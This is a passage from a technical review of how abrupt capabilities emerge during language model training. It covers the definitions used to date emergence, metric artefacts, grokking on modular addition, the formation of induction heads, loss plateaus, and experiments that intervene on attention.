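|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2 | 10 | 30 | 55 | 85 | 90 |
| Weak model | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

With a fixed threshold of 50%, the strong model acquires the capability at 80 billion tokens, and the weak model, which is wrong nine times out of ten, never does. If emergence means reaching half of the model's own best score, the strong model still acquires the capability at 80 billion tokens, but the weak model does so earlier, at 60 billion. If emergence is dated by the steepest rise in score, the weak model is also first, between 20 and 40 billion tokens, compared with 80 to 100 billion for the strong one.

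A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary, and noise can push a score over it too soon. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and the test has 20 questions. At any one checkpoint, the model has an 11% chance of scoring above 80%. Over five checkpoints with independent errors, it has a 43% chance of doing so at least once. Reusing the same questions makes the errors less independent, but the first crossing still tends to come early. Requiring the model to stay above the threshold for several consecutive checkpoints reduces this bias.

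Dating a capability by its steepest rise requires no threshold, but the date depends on how the researcher measures time. If accuracy rises by 20 points between steps 512 and 1,000 and by 30 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the earlier rise is far steeper per step, but the later one is steeper per doubling of the step number. Even a nearly straight curve can have a steepest point. Bau Lab's notes suggest also looking for other signs of a real transition, such as related measurements changing at the same time and the change recurring at a similar point in runs with other seeds.

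On a synthetic task, a less arbitrary option is to record when the model's loss falls clearly below that of the best partial solution. In the two-digit addition example, if the loss on the tens digit of new sums falls well below 0.688 nats and stays there, the model is using some information about the carry.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. As this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% and then 35%. A graph of exact matches would stay close to zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Over the same range, the total loss on the answer falls from 6.9 to 3.6 and then 1.1 nats,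 without a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument was about increasing model size, but it applies equally to checkpoints, so a jump in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model. A continuous measure may not always remove the jump, however. Zhao and colleagues report that, by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed abrupt improvement.

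Zhao and colleagues also checked their results with continuous measures. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in the answer and averaged it over the test examples. This is a natural counterpart to exact match, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The runs still formed two clusters. On the multiple-choice exam, the loss also formed two clusters when 10% of the data was exam questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). In some other settings, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy. But loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak across seeds. The models trained on Markov chains are another counterexample, because their loss itself stayed on a plateau and then dropped.

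A continuous measure can also look smooth because it ignores the structure of the task, so partial credit is useful only if it measures progress on the concept in question. A model that adds two-digit numbers but never carries gets every units digit right and 55% of the tens digits, an average of 77.5%. Learning to carry would raise this average to 100%, which looks like a modest improvement, but accuracy on the tens digit would go from 0% to 100% on sums whose units digits produce a carry.

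The average loss has the same weakness, so Kangaslahti and colleagues had to split it up to find the examples that required carrying. It is best to plot each seed separately, with exact-match accuracy alongside the loss on the tokens that depend on the concept.

### A shared order of emergence

The result of the broadest comparison so far depends largely on the choice of definition. Liu and colleagues tested whether different language models learn skills in the same order. Their 91 tasks include 53 simple ones, such as putting a word in upper case or translating it from Spanish, and 38 composites that chain simple operations. One composite requires a model to translate "hola" into English and reverse the result, giving "olleh". The models saw examples in the prompt and had to match each answer exactly.

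With a fixed threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs of models, with a mean of 0.81. The paper lists only nine models, which form 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the other nine. Without Pythia-2.8B the mean would be 0.82, so the finding would be the same. The more detailed comparisons use the nine listed models, but they count 93 to 107 tasks per pair instead of 91.

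Those comparisons show how much depends on the definition:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach a given fraction of their own best score without being able to do the task, as in the invented example above. They argue that a fixed threshold better reflects when the underlying computation starts to work. This is plausible, but a fixed threshold also makes agreement between models more likely. Almost any model will cross a high threshold late on a difficult task, even if the models begin to improve on it at different times. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its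 order, so two models that fail at the same tasks will appear to match in timing. The results are therefore good evidence that models become competent at these tasks in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they start learning them in that order.

Three of the six logic tasks also have only 12 questions each, which appear to need true-or-false answers. A model guessing at random would have a 39% chance of scoring above 50% at any given checkpoint, but only a 2% chance of scoring above 80%.

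In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The test for that component used whole sentences, while the composite tests used single words, so the component test may have required a harder skill than the composites did.

Some of this order comes from the scoring. A model that is right 85% of the time on each of two operations, with independent errors, will be right only 72% of the time on a task that requires both. Its score on each operation passes the 80% threshold while its score on the combined task does not, even if it learned all three at once. The order is therefore compatible with models building composite skills out of simpler ones, but doesn't establish that they do.

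Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite would develop without testing the model on it during training. They represented each task by a vector, usually the average of the model's activations just before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves, so the team predicted each held-out composite's curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

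Averaged over 26 composites, R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how well their shapes match but not their heights. The average error in predicted accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When the team predicted from simple tasks alone, this error grew by an average of 13.5 points, although R² changed much less and even rose for two models. Much of the predictions' accuracy therefore came from including other composites, some of which are very similar to the one being predicted, such as translating from French or from Spanish and then using capitals. The method also needs correct answers to calculate a task's vector, so it can reconstruct how a known capability developed but cannot forecast a new one.

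### Phases in ordinary predictions

Researchers can also date changes in a model's behaviour by comparing its predictions with those of simpler models, which doesn't require choosing a task or a pass mark. Michaelov and colleagues used n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in the training text. A model with n = 1 uses only how frequent each word is, while one with n = 2 uses the previous word. This extends Edelman and colleagues' method from Markov chains to natural text, for which no one can calculate the best possible predictions.

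The team took words from ordinary sentences absent from the training data. At each of more than 1,400 checkpoints, they measured how closely the probabilities the model assigned these words correlated with those of n-gram models for n = 1 to 5. The correlation with word frequency (n = 1) peaked first, followed by those with increasingly long sequences. As the models' predictions became more like those based on longer sequences, they moved away from those based on shorter ones, especially in larger models.

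The same phases appeared in transformers and in two other types of network, Mamba and RWKV, which summarise earlier text in a running state instead of using attention to look back at it. Michaelov and colleagues trained six models of each type, with different random seeds, on the same text. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93. The phases therefore can't depend on anything specific to attention, though attention may still affect when a transformer passes through them.

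Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. Any good predictor will give high probabilities to words that often follow a phrase, so this result does not show that the models were counting sequences. The three measures also overlap, since frequent words tend to score highly on all of them. The result is also compatible with the large differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found, because a correlation over tens of thousands of words would hardly change if one model had learned to carry digits and another had not.

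## Reading the algorithm as it forms: modular addition

Once researchers know when a jump happened, they can look for its mechanism in the checkpoints before and after it. The most complete example is a case of grokking in a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers worked out the algorithm the finished model uses, then examined earlier checkpoints to see how that algorithm had formed.

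### A delay of nearly a million steps

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of equations and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, the task was division modulo 97, which involves only the remainders 0 to 96, and the model trained on half of the equations. Each number was a separate token, so the model had no access to digits and had to learn about each number from the equations that contained it.

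Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen equations barely improved before step 100,000, so a run stopped at step 50,000 would have suggested that the model could only memorise. It took nearly a million steps to reach the same level as training accuracy. The loss on unseen equations rose until about step 100,000, as the model assigned higher probability to its wrong answers, and then began to fall.

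This was the first report of grokking. The delay between fitting the training set and generalising was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalise. On a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the equations in the training set, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose together. With weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, the model needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes to training.

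### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each step used the whole training set, so a step was also an epoch, or full pass through the data. The model memorised the training pairs quickly and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs.

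The algorithm it learned treats numbers as angles. Remainders repeat in a cycle, like the hours on a clock, where 11 + 3 gives 2. The model places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and its attention and MLP layers combine those of a and b:

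cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn around the circle ends at the same point.

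A sum modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The first two identities give a cosine of 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. Apart from rounding, these are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The third identity gives the scores in the first row below, and the second row gives the scores for k = 2.

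| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Using two frequencies instead of one widens the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. This matters more with a larger modulus. In the model for 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14 alone, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.990 on frequency 35. The model used five frequencies in all: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

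To check this account, Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites the model's scores for all pairs as a sum of waves. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was noise that slightly hurt performance. Models trained from four other seeds used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

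### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before a jump and tracks what causes the jump. Nanda and colleagues turned their check of the finished model into two such measures and applied them throughout training.

The restricted loss uses only the parts of the scores that depend on a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It shows how well the general algorithm would do without interference from the rest of the model. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. It shows how well the model would remember those pairs without the algorithm.

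The two measures divide training into three phases. The second phase is named after the "circuit", a set of model parts that together carry out one computation.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
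| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the model still answers the training pairs correctly, but the rising excluded loss shows that its answers increasingly depend on the key frequencies. The ordinary training and test losses do not reveal this change for 8,000 epochs. All five seeds finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

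### Why the jump comes late

By the end of circuit formation, the model has a largely working method for unseen sums, but it still gets them wrong. The parts that memorised the training pairs add noise to the scores for unseen pairs. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), this noise badly hampers the general algorithm until the algorithm is strong enough to compete with it.

Suppose the algorithm puts the right answer 4 points ahead of a certain wrong one, while the memorising parts put the wrong answer 10 points ahead, so the model answers wrongly. If the algorithm's lead later grows to 8 and the memorising parts' lead shrinks to 7, the model answers correctly, although neither lead changed abruptly. All unseen sums rely on the same algorithm, so the model starts answering many of them correctly at around the same time. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies,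 accuracy did rise earlier than in the intact model.

The sum of the squared weights falls slowly during circuit formation and sharply during clean-up, as weight decay removes the memorised answers. The jump in test accuracy therefore reflects a faster change in the weights, not just a gradual change crossing a threshold.

### The role of weight decay

With weight decay, training in effect minimises a combined loss:

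combined loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

A model with perfect training accuracy can still lower this total by getting the same answers from smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional pair, while a general one needs the same amount for any number of pairs. If memorising needed one unit of weight per 100 pairs and the general circuit needed 20 units, the general circuit would need less weight for any training set of more than 2,000 pairs. Training would then gradually move weight to it. Generalisation is delayed because the model learns the memorising circuit faster. In a simulation that replaced the circuits with two lookup tables, the delay vanished when both tables were equally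 fast to learn.

Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two effects they had not seen reported. A model that has grokked should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size, and a model trained on a dataset near that size should generalise late and only partly. They observed both effects, and in one case of partial generalisation test accuracy reached 83%. These results support the theory more strongly than a good fit to known curves would, because the theory predicted them in advance.

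The theory also implies that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Nanda and colleagues' models for addition modulo 53 fit this less well, because they never generalised at the usual strength but did at five times that strength. They may have needed longer training at the usual strength.

### Other explanations

Explicit weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) cites work by Gromov, who found grokking on modular arithmetic without any regularisation, the general term for methods such as weight decay that discourage memorising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which the weights even grew during the jump. Nanda and colleagues' models did need regularisation. Without it, their excluded loss never rose,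 which suggests that the general circuit was not forming. Nanda and colleagues speculate that brief instabilities in training can have the same effect as weight decay in other set-ups.

Another account focuses on the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to the fact that a model with a large norm can fit the training data without generalising. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five models of the same width had similar norms when they grokked, which suggests that the norm must fall below a threshold for a model to grok.

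Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm fixed. They trained small networks without attention on addition modulo 59 and first noted the norm at which an unconstrained model grokked. They then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value:

| Norm held at | Median steps to grokking |
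|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm tested, so there was no threshold in this range, but grokking took much longer at higher norms. At the highest norm it took more than 20,000 steps, so a run stopped at that point would have wrongly suggested that this norm prevented grokking. Rescaling once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

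These results also fit the efficiency account, since a model with a fixed norm can still lower its loss by moving weight to the more efficient circuit. But Truong and colleagues did not interfere with the circuits directly. The effect was much weaker in a model with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models include, so the weight norm may matter less in models that use it.

Another explanation, listed in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), is a shift from "lazy" to "rich" learning, in which the network first fits the training data with the features it started with and only later learns features suited to the task. This could explain grokking without weight decay. Grokking may have no single cause. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for the various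 explanations differs between tasks, architectures and training settings.

### Grokking in ordinary pretraining

Nanda and colleagues also trained a model on five-digit addition. When every batch contained new random sums, the training and test losses fell together, in sudden steps as the model learned different digits of the answer. A model trained on only 700 sums grokked. Sudden learning can therefore happen without grokking, which also requires a training set small enough to memorise.

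A large language model sees most of its text about once, so we have little reason to expect the same long delay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed so far. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

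Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless claim in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* to have found "local" grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They agree that the model as a whole does not grok, but argue that it memorises different groups of text at different times and generalises from each group after a delay. Kendiukhov repeats the claim as an established result.

Li and colleagues studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints, using 10,000 training samples from each of four domains, including mathematics and code. They counted a sample as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, and matched these groups to training samples on similar subjects. In the matched groups they show, accuracy rose sharply well after the training loss had levelled off.

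A low, stable loss doesn't show that the model has memorised a sample, because predictable text has a low loss even when the model has never seen it. Li and colleagues chose their thresholds so that 20–25% of samples would count as memorised, and tested values from 1.5 to 2.0 nats. A loss in that range corresponds to a typical probability of 14–22% for each correct token, far lower than recitation would produce. The researchers acknowledge that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it. Their definition of memorisation doesn't include a comparison with similar unseen text, which would have helped to separate memory from general skill.

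The leaps in accuracy follow largely from the way the questions were grouped. Suppose a model answers 100 more of 1,000 questions correctly at each of ten checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises steadily, but if a researcher groups the questions by when the model began answering them correctly, every group will leap from 0% to 100%. The delay could also arise because answering mathematics questions is harder than predicting mathematical text. The team also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the scores do not reflect pretraining alone.

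A second kind of evidence comes from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. After the loss on a group of samples levelled off, the router sent samples from the same domain along increasingly similar paths. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, but almost any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly across ten or fewer checkpoints. Pairs that mixed mathematics with code showed no such trend, which suggests a real change in how the model processes related text, though it doesn't show that the model had memorised the text first.

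For a more direct comparison, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters. They tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", a higher probability than its ungrammatical version, "Paula reference Robert". They separated questions whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. In five of the six eligible sets of questions, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the first group 100 to 900 steps before they did on the second. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag.

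However, phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn to handle sooner anyway. The random splits do not control for this. The team also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if only after the model had started to answer correctly. The lag may be real, but it is weak evidence that the models memorised first and generalised later.

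### What a progress measure costs

Nanda and colleagues could define the restricted loss only because they already knew the finished algorithm and its frequencies. Since the frequencies differ between seeds, each run needs its own analysis after training ends. They describe a version of the excluded loss that avoids this analysis by trying all 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest result, but it still assumes that the model works with frequencies. Another network may also learn a different algorithm for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", that transformers use for modular addition.

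Some internal measures keep changing after the jump. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions the model uses to represent its input numbers. In small networks without attention, the effective rank at the jump was three to five times its final value, and it kept falling for at least 10,000 more steps. By contrast, a frequency-based measure by Sivasankar, which Truong cites, settled about 1,700 steps before the jump on average. A checkpoint saved at the jump may therefore miss both the algorithm's formation and its final form.

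Researchers also cannot use these measures to predict when the test loss will suddenly drop, because Nanda and colleagues had no general rule for how far a circuit must develop first. Analysing even their one-layer model took a lot of manual work. For larger models, they suggest measuring the parts of a mechanism that researchers understand, such as induction heads.

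## Testing whether attention patterns cause sudden learning

Induction heads are easier to follow through training than the rotation algorithm for modular addition, because one simple test detects them in transformers of any size. They form within a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using its context. Researchers have tried to find out whether the formation of induction heads causes this improvement, and whether slow learning of attention patterns also explains other sudden improvements.

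### How an induction head works

Suppose the text so far is K R M K, where each letter is a token. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict R, because R followed the earlier K. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At each position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and copies it into the residual stream. Position 2 then holds R, together with the information that K came just before it.
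2. At position 4, the induction head computes a query from the current token, K. It compares the query with keys based on the copied information. The best match is position 2, because K came before it.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2 to the output, which raises the probability of R.

An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict them. A single layer of attention normally can't do this, because the key at each position has to reflect the token before it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training, so researchers can test for induction heads with a repeated random sequence of tokens.

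### A coincidence in time

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster. None of these changes happened in models with only one layer.

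The models' new mistakes were also evidence of induction heads. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

But the timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to combine the work of different layers at that moment, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. They also had only 15 checkpoints for each of the large models, so two changes that appeared simultaneous could have happened at different points in training.

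They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Each head could mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it, in a proportion s that it learned:

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

This performs the same function as the previous-token head. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This result is better evidence of causation than the coincidence, although easy access to pairs of adjacent tokens could also help other mechanisms.

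Switching off the induction heads in small models without MLPs removed almost all in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test on larger models, using artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

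To find out why the heads form when they do, researchers have also intervened during training.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0. The letters stand for images of handwritten characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look them up in the context.

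Two of the five possible labels appeared in the context. The model first learned to divide its probability between those two, which gave a loss of ln 2 (0.693 nats) and an accuracy of 50%. After a plateau, the loss fell almost to zero as induction heads formed.

The team explained the plateau with a simplified model in which several parts must work together. Suppose training has to bring the product of three numbers, a, b and c, to 1:

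loss = ½(1 − abc)²

The gradient pushes a upwards with a strength of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, because changing a has little effect on abc while b and c are small. If a researcher fixes b and c at 1, the push on a starts at 0.9, about 90 times as strong, and the plateau disappears.

Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to the transformer. Their technique, called clamping, fixes chosen activations throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce, while the rest of the model learns normally. For these experiments they left only one head active in the second layer.

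| Parts supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Attention to the previous token and copying of that token | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| All the parts that find the right label | Smooth fall |
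| All the parts except matching | Nearly smooth fall |

The team concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together. One brings forward the previous token, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output, which doesn't depend on learning where to attend. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern barely changed the loss curve, so slow learning of that pattern cannot explain the plateau by itself.

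The subcircuits also explain why the data affects the timing. Adding more character classes slowed only the learning of matching, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model.

The trained models contained several induction heads with overlapping roles. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the model reached 98% accuracy with that head alone. Switching off one head at a time could therefore make each one seem unimportant.

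### Why longer contexts delay the circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also found three parts when they analyzed a similar task mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. They proved that the weights can change in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is, if training uses the average gradient over all possible data and the data has no preferred direction.

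In experiments, only three of these 19 quantities were large at the end of training, and together they formed an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query to that item, and the third outputs the retrieved label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

The three always emerge in the same order:

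1. The output develops first. Untrained attention averages everything in the context, and this average contains a little of the correct label. With N item–label pairs, the benefit of using it is proportional to 1/N, so this stage takes a time proportional to N.
2. Matching comes next. It depends on a trace of each item that the untrained first layer happens to pass to its label. That trace is also proportional to 1/N, so the gradient is proportional to 1/N² and the wait to N².
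3. Attention to the previous item develops last, and quickly, because by then the other two parts can make use of it.

Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. Experiments with the simplified model matched this prediction. The proof of the timing assumes that only the three quantities can change, that all inputs are at right angles to one another and that the query always refers to the last pair. The exponent may be different in other settings. Gibson and colleagues' theory for Markov chains predicted a delay that grows slightly more slowly than the sequence length.

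### Changing the length of a plateau

Many tasks that don't need an induction head also have plateaus. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbours modulo 17. The list 5, 9, 14, for example, gives 5, 14, 6. Each training step used new random lists of 16 numbers, so the delay in learning was not a case of grokking.

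During the plateau, the model got the first output right but failed on most of the others. Other tasks had partial solutions too. When trained to add numbers with up to four digits, the model learned early whether the sum would have a fifth digit. For Markov chains, Edelman and colleagues found evidence that such simpler solutions delay the final one.

The model also repeated itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its hidden states, the vectors it uses to make predictions, became nearly parallel at different positions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Hidden states this similar leave the model little basis for giving different answers.

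Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each output. This share began rising while the loss was still on a plateau, and gradually reached nearly 0.8. They then intervened in two ways.

First, they multiplied the attention on the relevant numbers by a constant. Multiplying it by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity of the hidden states to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau and the repetition.

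Second, they took parts from a fully trained model, froze them and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared when they froze the trained embeddings and attention weights, but remained when they froze only the trained MLP, or only the trained embeddings and output layer. So the main obstacle in this task was learning where to attend. The result may differ from the clamping experiments because this task needs only one layer of attention, so no second head has to learn to use the first one's output.

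Ordinary language models go through a similar phase. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity of hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers consisted of one repeated token. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 by step 600. Gopalani and Hu didn't intervene in these models, so the results don't show that attention causes the high similarity or the repetition.

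### Suppressing attention in a masked language model

Intervening on attention is harder in models trained on natural text because nobody knows the ideal attention pattern. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used grammar as a guide in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained versions of BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some attention heads in such models specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object.

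These heads appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000–30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, started to rise sharply soon afterwards. To test whether the heads caused this improvement, the team added a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The team fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

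| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the suppressed models still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty used to suppress it also discourages a model from using related words for any purpose, so it could harm grammar even if specialised heads had no special role.

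Encouraging this attention did not improve the final BLiMP score and made the model much worse at predicting words. The benefit of brief suppression suggests that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy early in training, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Without syntactic attention, the loss began a separate sharp fall at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that fall produced the worst models, and longer suppression prevented the usual surge in syntactic attention.

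### Patching later attention into an earlier checkpoint

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the role of attention in ordinary language models without retraining them. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

Each of the four tasks had a single prompt. The model had to finish a repeated string, complete a word that had already appeared, continue a numbered list, or name the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary. A model passed if it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

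For each run that passed at the final checkpoint, the team used binary search to find the point of emergence. They tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the earlier half if the model passed or of the later half if it failed, and so on. This took about eight tests per run instead of one for each of the 154 checkpoints. They estimated the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first passing checkpoint and the one before it.

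The point in training at which models learned to finish the repeated string varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned it, while some smaller models never did. The probability of the correct token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the sudden learning wasn't an artefact of the pass mark.

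Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the later version. The values that the head averaged, and all the other weights, still came from the earlier checkpoint.
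3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, leaving out heads that had merely shifted their attention towards the first token in the prompt.
4. They replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

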